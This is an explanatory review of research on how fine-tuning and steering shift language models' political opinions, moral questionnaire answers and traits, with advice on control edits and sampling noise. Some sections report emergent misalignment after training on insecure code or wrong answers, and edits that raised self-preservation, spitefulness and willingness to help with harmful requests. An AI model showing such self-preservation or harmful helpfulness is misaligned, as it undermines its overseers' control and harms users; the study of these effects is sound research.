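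Graham and colleagues also wrote datasets that a business might plausibly use, since few companies would choose to train a model on country music or partisan economics. One has 62 questions about business and finance, such as how to set prices or invest a portfolio, with answers from a market-oriented or a progressive point of view. Another has about 50 questions for a human resources department, with answers that emphasise diversity and equity. A judge model rated the trained models' free-text answers on other subjects, but the models didn't take the three surveys. By these ratings, the finance data had about three quarters of the effect of the academic economics data, and the human resources data had 90 per cent of the effect of the left-leaning economics data.

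Mixing an equal number of general assistant answers into the training set of academic economics answers halved the leftward shift in free text and nearly eliminated the rightward one. The researchers suggest that the rightward shift was easier to dilute because the unedited model already leaned left.

They also trained models on human-written questions and answers from the websites of American think tanks, 147 from the right and 92 from the left, and the ratings again moved in the expected directions. This is weaker evidence of drift, because the material was openly political and covered some of the subjects in the test. But it shows that the effect doesn't depend on machine-written answers.

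### Training on openly political answers

Researchers had already seen political views spread from one topic to another when models were trained on openly partisan data. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, both now long outdated, on 1,000 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about a single topic, such as race or immigration. They removed training questions that also touched on any of the other five topics they studied. GPT-4 then rated the edited models' answers on all six topics as left, right or neutral. Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race, for instance, made it lean strongly to the right on science.

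Chen and colleagues worried that the edited models might only have picked up partisan phrasing, which GPT-4 would detect on any subject. They therefore gave the models the Political Compass Test and scored the answers with the test's own method. Whatever the training topic, training on left-leaning answers moved a model towards the libertarian left, and training on right-leaning answers moved it towards the authoritarian right.

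Training on 100 answers about gender and sexuality was enough to clearly shift Llama-2-7B's views on the economy and race in either direction, although 100 right-leaning answers had almost no effect on its views on immigration. A thousand partisan answers also shifted the model when the researchers mixed them with 52,000 general ones. The effects probably look larger than they would be in ordinary use, because the prompt for generating answers told the models to take a distinct political position, whether left, right or neutral.

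In the more recent *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) repeated their training runs, which neither Graham and colleagues' main comparison nor the early work did. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated user feedback derived from the answers of real Democrats and Republicans in OpinionQA. One model in each pair learned from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic, and the other from one that was 90 per cent Republican. They trained five pairs for each of three model families and tested them on questions that divide the parties.

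The strictest test left a whole area of politics out of the training, such as foreign policy or economic policy and welfare, and asked only about that area. Pairs of Qwen2.5-1.5B models disagreed on 40 per cent of these questions with one prompt format and 34 per cent with another. In every run, the model with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. The partisan difference between the Qwen models was roughly two thirds as large as in pairs trained on all areas under one format, and more than four fifths as large under the other.

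The other two families were less consistent. Mistral-7B showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS-20B's difference depended on the subject and the prompt. Some of the tests are very small, and the one on foreign policy has only eight questions. Because Törnberg and colleagues didn't train any pair of models on the same feedback, part of the disagreement within each pair may be random variation from training. The consistent direction of the Qwen results is therefore better evidence than the number of answers that differed.

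How far a shift spreads seems to depend on how closely the new subject is related to the training topic. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal and conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from direct politics. This fits the economics results, where the social axis moved less than the economic one, but is harder to reconcile with the music results.

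### Sports teams, Trump's style and neutral conversations

Sports team preferences, like musical taste, tend to go with politics in the United States. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples in which the assistant names a team from the American South as its favourite, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal, and registered nine questions in advance. These asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on subjects such as abortion, gun rights, immigration and the two main parties.

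Both edited models' answers changed a good deal. The unedited model put more than 95 per cent of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions, while the edited models spread theirs over several. The unedited model rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both edited models often rated it at 0. But the two edited models mostly changed in the same way, and neither moved clearly to the left or right. For instance, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

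The two datasets differ in little except the teams, so each model serves as a rough control for the other. If southern and coastal teams have nearly the same effect, the teams' regional associations can't explain much of it. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since the unedited model normally says it has none, or may have become less coherent. Some of the models' explanations support the second idea. After rating gay marriage 1 out of 9, the southern model sometimes wrote that it had meant to say 9.

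Another possible explanation is the form of the training data. Every example asked the same question, about the assistant's favourite team, and nearly every one gave a different answer. Training on this teaches a model to spread its probability over many short replies, and it may have done the same with the ratings. The music data had 100 different questions, and the answers all expressed the same preference. The two experiments may have had different outcomes because of this difference in data or because they used different models.

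Writing style can also shift political answers, even when the content has little to do with politics. A researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini then rated almost all the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. After training on the rewritten excerpts, GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian over ten runs of the Political Compass Test. Training on an equal mixture of rewritten and original excerpts produced a smaller shift.

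The obvious explanation is that GPT-4.1 associated the style with Trump and his politics. Another is possible because a different OpenAI model wrote the training text, so traits could have passed between the two models in the hidden way that Graham and colleagues tried to avoid. Repeating the experiment with text written by another company's model would help to show which explanation is right.

A weaker cue had no detectable effect on opinions. Researchers trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on conversations about neutral subjects. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs of replies in which people from one country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico) had preferred one reply to the other. If the copies had also picked up national opinions, each copy's survey answers should have ended up closer to those of its raters' country than to those of the other three. The British and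 American copies were closer by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Chilean and Mexican copies were further away by 0.03 and 0.02, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

This result doesn't rule out drift, since the researchers measured only similarity to national groups. The cue was also faint, because a statistical classifier using only style could tell the American copy's writing from the British copy's just 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Neutral conversations may contain too little information about a rater's nationality for a small model to learn from.

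### Does the model infer a type of person?

One proposed cause is that the model learns what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a general version of this idea. A language model first learns to imitate many characters from human-written text. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. According to Anthropic, this refinement stays roughly within the range of characters the model can already imitate. If so, training on 100 answers that praise country music could make the assistant more like the country music fans in the human-written text, who are also more likely to be conservative.

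The music and Trump experiments fit this explanation, since their training data contains strong clues about the speaker but almost nothing about policy. Graham and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music. Its free-text answers on personal relationships moved to the right, while those on the environment moved slightly to the left. The researchers attribute this mixed result to the character, because a snobbish music professor has no obvious place on the political spectrum. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is usually possible to think of some character who fits. Predictions made in advance are a fairer test, and of these, the one about country music succeeded and the one about sports teams failed.

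More direct evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to behave badly in general. In an OpenAI example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank after it was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after such training. It found several patterns that correspond to badly behaved characters, and one, a "toxic persona", controlled the behaviour most strongly. The study did not examine political opinions, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

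It may also matter whether the training text states beliefs or supplies facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also trained models on documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis as facts. The models' attitudes changed on questions directly about those subjects but not on loosely related ones. Training on conversations in which a speaker states political beliefs had a wider effect, perhaps because such conversations reveal more about the speaker.

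If characters are the cause, the training setting should also affect how far a change spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports on 120 models trained on four non-political behaviours, including flattery and a habit of mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. Behaviour learned under a prompt close to the model's usual assistant character spread to more settings than behaviour learned under an unusual one. Graham and colleagues trained their models without a system prompt, which is presumably close to the usual character and therefore among the conditions where wide effects are most likely. The spread may also be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a regular statistical relationship, across several model families, between how often a trained trait appears in the training domain and how often it appears in others. It is not yet known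 whether political opinions follow the same pattern.

Two other results from Graham and colleagues fit less well. When they told the unedited GPT-4.1 in its system prompt that it was an economist who emphasises market efficiency, it took on an academic tone, but its views shifted less coherently than when they showed it example answers. They also asked the edited models about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork in the road. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" more often than the unedited model did, and those trained on left-leaning economics mostly chose them less often. The researchers think this may be a shallow association between words, and a similar association could contribute to some of the survey shifts.

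### Do topics share "political neurons"?

The other main explanation is that the model uses the same neurons for different topics. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that computes one number from many inputs. If the same neurons affect answers on guns, immigration and taxes, training that alters them for one topic will affect the others too.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons linked to political stance in four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each of six topics, they trained one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones, using the data from Chen and colleagues. They then ran both copies on the same text and measured how much each neuron's activity differed. About 4 per cent of neurons differed strongly on all six topics,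 and the researchers classed these as general political neurons. Roughly another 0.65 per cent differed strongly only on particular topics.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the general neurons affect the answers by recording these neurons' activity in a right-trained copy and inserting it into the unedited model while it wrote. The model's answers moved to the right on all the topics. When the researchers did the same with the neurons for a single topic, answers on that topic moved considerably and answers on the others moved only a little. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the activity of the chosen neurons.

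They then froze the general neurons, so that fine-tuning could not change their weights, and trained the models on right-leaning answers again. Opinions still shifted on the target topic, but shifted less on other topics. Freezing the same number of random neurons gave no such benefit. The researchers report an average reduction of 20 per cent, which seems to mean points on their scale rather than a relative drop. For Llama-3.1-8B, the typical shift on other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, or by about a third. Most of the spread remained, so these neurons can explain only part of it.

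Evidence from another part of the model, its attention heads, also suggests that languages share components. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), adjusting the output of selected heads steered a model's political leaning in several languages at once. Similar sharing may have allowed English-language training to affect GPT-4.1's answers to the Wahl-O-Mat in German.

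The two explanations are compatible, since the general neurons could be part of how a model represents a conservative or progressive speaker. But Zhang and colleagues trained their models only on openly political answers, so their results don't explain how training on a taste in music could affect the same neurons. Graham and colleagues consider the cause of their own results an open question and suggest looking for a single internal pattern that accounts for the shifts. Another useful test would be to freeze the general political neurons in an open model such as Gemma, train it on the country music answers, and see whether its politics still change.

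## What do they show after an edit to a trait, a value or a moral judgement?

Developers who edit a model's character usually want to make it kinder, say, or more cooperative, or to change how it judges a certain kind of act, not to give it opinions on economics or music. Surveys have so far revealed less about these edits than about edits to opinions and tastes. In two studies, models' answers to moral questionnaires changed greatly after harmful training, but partly because the models used the rating scale differently. Researchers who edited traits and values also found side effects, mostly with instruments other than surveys. Very few seem to have edited a model's personality and then given it an opinion poll.

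### Moral ratings after training on insecure code

The best-known case of emergent misalignment comes from training a model to write code with security holes. Costa and Vicente gave models the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* before and after such training. They fine-tuned one copy each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on insecure code, and another copy of each on secure code as a control edit. The insecure code made all four models behave worse. For example, GPT-4.1's score for good behaviour in free-text answers, as rated by a judge model, fell from 93 to 42 out of 100.

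Each version then answered the 30 scored items ten times as each of 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, giving about 30,000 ratings per version. After training on insecure code, all four models gave more ratings at the ends of the scale. GPT-4o's share of such ratings rose from 19 to 73 per cent, but the control edit alone produced more than half of that rise.

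The mean divergence from the unedited models was 2.03 bits after insecure code and 0.57 after secure code, where 0 would mean identical distributions of ratings. Each figure averages all 16 pairings of an unedited model with an edited one, so most compare two different models. A developer would care more about how far each model moved from its own unedited version. By that measure, insecure code moved the ratings 3.0 to 5.2 times as far as secure code did.

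These figures describe a change in how the models use the scale, which a foundation's average score can hide. The same change occurred on the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which asks about personality rather than right and wrong. GPT-4o chose an end of the scale in 30 per cent of answers before the edit, 27 per cent after secure code and 60 per cent after insecure code. So the move to extreme ratings is probably not a moral change, or at least not only a moral one.

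The ratings also became less stable. Costa and Vicente scored how consistent a model's ratings were when the same character answered the same item ten times. This score fell by an average of 75 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code, so fine-tuning of either kind accounts for most of the loss. The two edits differed more in how far apart the repeated ratings were. When the ratings differed, they usually spanned a single point after secure code but often two or more after insecure code. After insecure code, GPT-4o's ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and item, compared with 2 after secure code and none before the edit.

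General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. None of the four lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a sample of 228 knowledge questions. All three versions of GPT-4o also got 300 out of 300 right on a test that required them to look up numbers from 0 to 5 in a small table and reply in the questionnaire's format.

Costa and Vicente also ran the questionnaire without giving the models a character to play, which is closer to what a developer would do. The unedited models rated care and fairness above authority and purity, much as American liberals do. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rated all five moral foundations highly. Qwen3 moved somewhat in the same direction, and Qwen3.5 mostly kept the differences between its ratings. A developer who looked only at the care and fairness scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or Qwen3 would have seen little wrong with the edited model.

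The edited models' answers differ from those of a villain. When the researchers told the unedited versions of those three models to play eight unpleasant characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard, the care and fairness scores were low. This complicates the idea that an edited model simply answers as the sort of person who would have written its training data. Costa and Vicente suggest that training on insecure code also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They found some support for this in Qwen3, where the internal activity for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, mainly in the last layers.

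The size of the effect seems to depend on the training recipe. The researchers also trained two Qwen models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with gentler settings. This increased the differences between the characters' average ratings by 4 to 16 per cent, compared with 37 to 112 per cent after training on insecure code.

The researchers left another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, out of the main analysis because it responded so badly to training on both kinds of code. After training on insecure code, it answered most open-ended prompts with code, and the judge could score only 18 of its 240 replies. It still filled in the moral questionnaire, giving the top rating 75 per cent of the time. An edited model can therefore complete a survey even if it no longer works properly.

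### Wrong trivia answers

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used the newer MFQ-2 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on harmful data, either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then retrained the harmful models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated from 1 to 5 how well each of the questionnaire's 36 statements described them, repeating each rating ten times.

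Their scores show whether a model still leans the way the unedited model said it leaned, but not whether that way is good. The researchers also asked the models directly which side of each foundation they were on, for example care or harm. They then placed the questionnaire ratings on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. A score near −0.5 means strong agreement with the side the unedited model had favoured, 0 means no preference, and a score near 0.5 means agreement with the opposite side.

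| Training data | Unedited | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Code | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

Wrong trivia answers moved the average by 0.26 and changed its sign. If the conversion from ratings is linear, that is about one point on the 1-to-5 scale. The shift was especially clear on care. Corrective training then moved the average back past its starting point, so the repaired model still differed from the unedited one.

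Training on insecure code moved the average the other way, further towards the side that the unedited models had favoured, although the code-trained models had become more harmful by other tests. Results for individual foundations were also inconsistent. Vaugrante and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire, because they consider some of its items ambiguous for a language model. They note that the trivia-trained models switched sides on equality and purity when asked directly, but not in their MFQ-2 answers. They also report that the code-trained models often produced random or irrelevant output, such as instructions for writing code.

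Costa and Vicente's results suggest another explanation, because they found that the same public collection of insecure code made GPT-4.1 give high ratings on every foundation. If that happened here, the scores would move towards −0.5 wherever the unedited model had sided with care, loyalty and so on, even if its moral views had not grown stronger. The raw ratings could settle this, since under this explanation they should have risen together on all six foundations.

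It is also hard to say how much of either shift comes from harmful content. The corrective training started from the harmful models, so there is no control in which the unedited models were trained on correct trivia or secure code. This is a serious gap because secure code alone changed the ratings so much in the other study.

### Training for a value

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied edits that developers are more likely to make on purpose than training on harmful data, such as making a model more honest, empathetic or creative. They used four public collections of paired replies, which developers use to teach models what a better reply looks like, and had a language model list the values each reply expressed. To train for honesty, they kept the pairs in which exactly one reply expressed honesty and trained the model being edited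 to prefer that reply. They did this for 15 values, including two bad ones (deception and violence), on eight models from three families. The strongest version of the edit also used a system prompt with an instruction to express the value.

The researchers collected the edited models' answers to 6,360 writing prompts and had a language model label the values expressed in them. In the chat version of Mistral, the target value appeared in 3 per cent of texts before the edit and 49 per cent afterwards, averaged over the 15 values. With the system prompt alone the figure was 43 per cent, and with the training alone it was less than 5 per cent, so most of the increase came from the system prompt.

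Training for creativity also brought out innovation, training for justice brought out fairness, and training for honesty brought out respect and transparency. Some of these are hardly side effects, because a text that appeals to justice will usually mention fairness too.

The effects on safety were less predictable. Arora and colleagues gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Models edited for empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often than before, and models edited for violence or deception refused less often. But the edit for creativity reduced refusals even more. All 15 edits also made the models express more empathy and validate the user more. Since even the edit for violence did this, the effect may come from the editing procedure rather than from any particular value. A control edit with neutral pairs would help to check this. Scores on tests of general knowledge and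 school mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed these effects.

The writing prompts covered 212 political issues, from environmental sustainability to fascism. The researchers counted the values in the resulting texts but not the positions the texts took, so the study doesn't show whether making a model more empathetic also moves it left or right. Scoring the same texts for stance could show this with fairly little extra work. It would be best to start with the texts from neutral prompts, which make up a third of the total, since the other prompts ask for a favourable or unfavourable treatment of the issue.

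### Training for a trait

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, carried out the most systematic search for side effects of trait edits. They edited models to show more of each of 24 traits in turn, including agreeableness, narcissism, willingness to take risks and readiness to help with harmful requests, and measured how the other 23 changed. They used four editing methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewarded the edited model for showing the trait. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, a version of it without chat training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

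For each trait, the models wrote free-text replies to at least 100 scenarios instead of answering a survey, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100. The researchers stretched the scale near its ends so that changes there would count for more, and expressed every shift in standard deviations.

Across 237 successful edits, an untargeted trait typically shifted about a quarter as much as the target (median ratio 0.27). Stronger edits tended to have larger side effects. These figures can't be used to predict how far the same edits would move answers to OpinionQA, because the scenarios and scoring are so different. But they suggest that side effects are a normal part of editing a trait.

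Some apparently harmless edits made a worrying trait stronger in all three models. The largest such effects of fine-tuning were as follows.

| Trait the edit aimed at | Trait that also rose | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Helping with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Helping with harmful requests | 0.65 |
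| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

The second row is perhaps the most useful warning, because a developer might well want a model to be cooperative. The edit doesn't explain all of the increase in willingness to help with harmful requests, since Qwen3.5-9B changed in that way after most kinds of fine-tuning. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who chooses a battery by analogy with people. Training for cooperation also made the models less agreeable and less caring towards the user, and research on human personality would predict the opposite of all three changes.

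Analogies with people have some predictive value. When Hunter and colleagues used known correlations between human traits to predict the side effects of fine-tuning, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well, at 0.35, when it forecast the results from descriptions of the tests. The best predictor was the effect of the same fine-tuning on the other models, at 0.71. A system prompt aimed at the same trait reached 0.58, so developers could use one to estimate side effects with little compute before they train. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning had less similar side effects, with a correlation of 0.42. If a battery of tests finds no side effects after one method of editing, another method with the same target could therefore still have them.

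The researchers ran each edit only once. They also note that an example reply written to show one trait always hints at others, so some side effects may come from the wording of the examples.

### Changing a single moral judgement

In theory, an edit to one judgement about one kind of act should have the fewest side effects. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested this with about 1,200 edits, each replacing a common judgement with an unusual one. GPT-4 wrote the edits, which were divided among four ethical theories. For example, the unedited model might complete a sentence about cheating in an exam with "dishonesty", and the edit would change this to "creativity". They compared fine-tuning with ROME, a weight-editing method that makes a small calculated change to one layer of the model. They also tested two methods that leave the weights alone and supply the new judgement through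 added examples or a second model.

For each edit, they wrote ten "neighbourhood" prompts about similar acts to which the old judgement should still apply, then measured how much the edit changed the probability of the judgement word. The changes were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.0004 for ROME and 0.0009 for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to it. The largest was 0.0027, for the method that adds examples to the prompt.

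Ripa and Davies call this check limited, though its numbers look reassuring. It records absolute changes in probability, so a word could become ten times as likely, going from 1 chance in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, and add less than 0.001 to the score. Ten prompts close to the target also can't show whether the model's views on abortion or taxes changed. The main experiments used GPT2-XL, a 2019 model that is far weaker than the models companies now offer customers.

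ROME's edits also generalised poorly to new wordings. The edited model gave the new judgement almost every time for the original wording, but only 27 per cent of the time when the researchers reworded the act. With LoRA, the edit carried over to 86 per cent of the reworded acts. An edit that misses most paraphrases of its target is unlikely to affect answers to a distant poll question, but it is also of little use.

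In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) found far larger side effects from edits to political facts. They edited what a model reports about the views of American public figures, for instance making it write that Donald Trump supports higher taxes on the wealthy, then asked about the same person's views on other issues. A judge gave 2 points for the person's real position with supporting evidence, 1 for the position without sound evidence, and 0 otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.73 before the edits and 0.08 after edits with ROME. Since any correct position earns at least 1 point, the edited model gave the real position in at most 8 per cent of cases. On questions about other people's views on the edited issue, its average fell less, from 1.74 to 0.75.

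These edits concern what a model reports about other people, not its own views, so the results are not direct evidence of opinion drift. They are still a reason to doubt the near-zero figures from *CounterMoral*, because both studies used the same editing method. The studies also used different models, which may explain part of the difference in results. I suspect the measure matters more, because Cao and colleagues graded whole answers, while Ripa and Davies tracked the probability of a word.

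### Steering one concept and measuring others

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested whether activation steering towards one concept also affects others. They built 33 directions in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B from sets of opposite words, such as soft and hard, feminine and masculine, or good and bad. They then steered the model along one direction while it rated common words on another, for example by choosing whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad". They tested 1,056 combinations and averaged the results for each over 1,000 words.

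The side effects were partly predictable. The more similar two directions were inside the model, the more steering along one changed the ratings on the other. This correlation was 0.59 when the system prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat and 0.74 when it said to respond as a conservative Republican.

The system prompt also changed how the directions relate to each other. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity between "hard" and "conservative" was 0.39 under the conservative prompt but only 0.08 under the liberal one. Steering a model towards "hard" would therefore probably make its word ratings more conservative under the conservative prompt and have much less effect under the liberal one. Across all the combinations, differences in similarity between the two prompts predicted differences in the side effects, with a correlation of 0.69.

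Kozlowski and colleagues measured word associations, and a model can associate "police" with "good" without taking a position on police funding. But their results suggest that an opinion survey should be run with the system prompt that the steered model will have in use, since side effects may differ under another prompt. Comparing directions inside the model beforehand could also help researchers choose which topics to cover.

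### Personality edits and opinion polls

The scenario tests by Hunter and colleagues offer some support for the idea that a more agreeable model would favour more lenient punishment. Across their edited models, agreeableness and care for the user tended to rise and fall together, while punitiveness moved the opposite way. It is still unknown whether such a model would also answer Pew's questions on criminal justice differently.

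The obvious test is to give a model OpinionQA before and after editing one personality trait, but few studies have done this. Graham and colleagues gave polls to models trained on opinions and tastes, not on personality traits. The closest study may be *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), which gives models a moral orientation and then places them on a political map. Its researchers knew of no earlier work that had deliberately varied a model's moral orientation to see the effect on its politics.

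*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) covers part of the question. It used prompts that describe a person, and found that different descriptions led to different Political Compass results, with a wider range of positions in larger models. The shifts were linked to occupations and interests in the descriptions as well as to openly political cues. A description of a whole person changes many things at once, so it can't show the effect of a single trait. Three of the four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also moved the wrong way, shifting right on the economic axis when the prompt described a left-wing libertarian.

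An older study, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), gave each model a personality test and the Political Compass Test together 100 times. For GPT-4, openness to experience correlated only weakly with the two political scores (−0.05 and −0.19). This is limited evidence about edits, because repeated runs of one unedited model probably differ only slightly in personality, whereas an edit could change it a great deal.

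Researchers who edit personality tend to check social skills instead of opinions. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), adjusting a model's internal activity to make it more extraverted improved its expressive skill and its grasp of other people's perspectives, but made it worse at managing details. The researchers note that this matches findings in people. The human pattern did not hold for cooperation, and this contrast suggests that developers can't tell in advance which trait edits will behave as psychology predicts.

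For the missing test, questions that offer a choice between policies or levels of importance are better than agree-or-disagree statements, which a more agreeable model might accept regardless of content. The model also has to show the edited trait during the poll. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which gives simulated people personalities and studies how their opinions spread, warns that a model's personality scores change with the wording and order of the items and with the earlier conversation, so it would make sense to repeat a few personality questions in the middle of the poll and at the end.

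## How large must a shift be before the edit can be blamed?

An edited model's answers can differ from the unedited model's for three reasons. Models answer partly at random, so the difference may be chance. Almost any further training changes a model a little, so the training procedure may be responsible, whatever the examples contain. Or the content of the examples may have changed the model's views, which is usually what people mean when they blame an edit. A developer deciding whether to release the model should care about shifts from both procedure and content, because users get the same answers whichever is responsible. But the remedy depends on the cause, since rewriting the examples won't help much if training on almost anything would have moved the answers.

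### Chance differences

Two samples of answers from the same unedited model will rarely match. Suppose a model splits evenly between the two options of an item and is asked ten times in each of two batches. It might choose the first option six times in one batch and four in the other, an apparent shift of 0.2 although nothing has changed. Over many such items, these chance differences cancel in the average signed shift but not in the average unsigned shift, which is about 0.18 in this example. Adding items brings the measured unsigned average closer to 0.18, not to zero. Asking each item 100 times per batch reduces it to about 0.06.

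The right baseline for an unsigned shift is therefore the unsigned shift between two samples of the unedited model, not zero. If those two samples differ by 0.18 and the edited model differs from the unedited one by 0.25, only the excess of 0.07 is evidence of drift. Sampling the edited model twice also makes sense, because an edit that makes a model less certain also makes its answers noisier.

Reading the answer probabilities directly removes most of this noise. It doesn't remove the randomness from training, because two copies of a model trained on the same examples in different orders will not end up identical.

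### What balanced economics did to GPT-4.1

A control edit shows what the editing procedure does to a model when the training data lacks the suspect content. As a control, Graham and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on their balanced economics answers, using the same settings as for the other copies. The balanced answer on the best tax base, for example, weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost without making a recommendation.

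| Measure | Unedited | Balanced economics | Right-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans | +0.047 | +0.034 | +0.008 |
| Political Compass, economic axis | −8.38 | −3.50 | −4.00 |
| Political Compass, social axis | −8.10 | −5.74 | −6.62 |
| Wahl-O-Mat, agreement with the FDP | 49% | 55% | 63% |
| Wahl-O-Mat, agreement with the AfD | 24% | 34% | 34% |

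On the Political Compass, GPT-4.1 moved 4.4 points to the right on economics when edited with right-leaning arguments and 4.9 points when edited with balanced ones. Without the balanced copy, a reader would have attributed the first shift to the slant of the arguments, but this test shows no sign that the slant added to it.

The slant of the training accounts for most of the shift in the OpinionQA results. The party difference fell by 0.039 after right-leaning training and by 0.013 after balanced training, so about two thirds of the fall can be attributed to the slant. The Wahl-O-Mat results are mixed. Agreement with the pro-market FDP rose much more after training on right-leaning economics than after training on balanced economics. Agreement with the AfD rose by ten points after either, so it would be a mistake to conclude that free-market arguments had made the model more sympathetic to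 the far right.

Without a control, a before-and-after comparison can also understate an edit's effect. The copy trained on left-leaning economics was only 1.6 points to the left of the unedited model on the Political Compass's economic axis, but 6.5 points to the left of the balanced copy.

The instruments may disagree because Political Compass scores reflect only the model's most likely answers, while OpinionQA uses the whole distribution of answers. Milder answers also pull a Political Compass score towards the centre, and the unedited GPT-4.1 was near the left-libertarian corner. Balanced training moved it towards the centre on both axes and brought its OpinionQA answers closer to those of both Democrats and Republicans. The model seems more likely to have learned to hedge than to have moved to the right, though only its answers to individual questions could confirm this.

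Balanced economics is an imperfect test of the procedure, however. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced material has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views, and their free-text ratings offer some support. On a scale from 0 to 1, training on balanced academic answers moved the model 0.05 to the right on average across ten subjects, compared with 0.20 for right-leaning ones. When the same balanced answers had a chatty tone, the shift was only 0.02. If training itself were the cause, tone should have made little difference.

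Two control edits would therefore help, one with balanced material on the edit's topic and one on an unrelated topic. The replication on Gemma-3 12B includes both. A judge model rated its free-text answers as 0.039 further right after right-leaning economics, 0.060 after balanced economics and 0.032 after 100 accurate answers about food safety. The first shift is hard to attribute to free-market arguments, because the food safety edit produced one nearly as large. The slant did make a difference in the forced-choice test, where the share of left-coded picks fell by 18 percentage points after right-leaning economics, 7 after balanced economics and 2 after food safety.

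Control edits need to be tested as carefully as any other edit. GPT-4.1's forced-choice test originally always listed the right-coded option first. With that order, the balanced copy and the unedited model both picked the left-coded option 61 per cent of the time, so the control edit seemed to have had no effect. With the order reversed, the balanced copy picked it 58 per cent of the time and the unedited model 78 per cent.

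### Neutral data and movement common to all edits

Training on material with no political content can move political scores about as often as training on politics. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on four kinds of task, using one neutral and one political dataset per task. The neutral datasets contained film reviews, general conversations, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. The political ones contained news articles, conversations between American voters and chatbots, political question-and-answer sessions and summaries of political news.

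Across both axes of the Political Compass Test, scores differed significantly from those of the unedited models in 26 of 32 comparisons after neutral training and in 24 of 32 after political training. On 8 Values, the counts were 45 and 52 out of 64.

Political and non-political training data changed the scores about equally often, so a significant shift after political training is weak evidence that the political content caused it. The shifts differed in size and sometimes in direction. Llama 3 moved 0.7 points one way on the social axis after training on mathematics problems and 1.6 points the other way after political questions and answers. Mistral moved 4.3 points on the economic axis after training on summaries of scientific papers, nearly twice as far as after summaries of political news.

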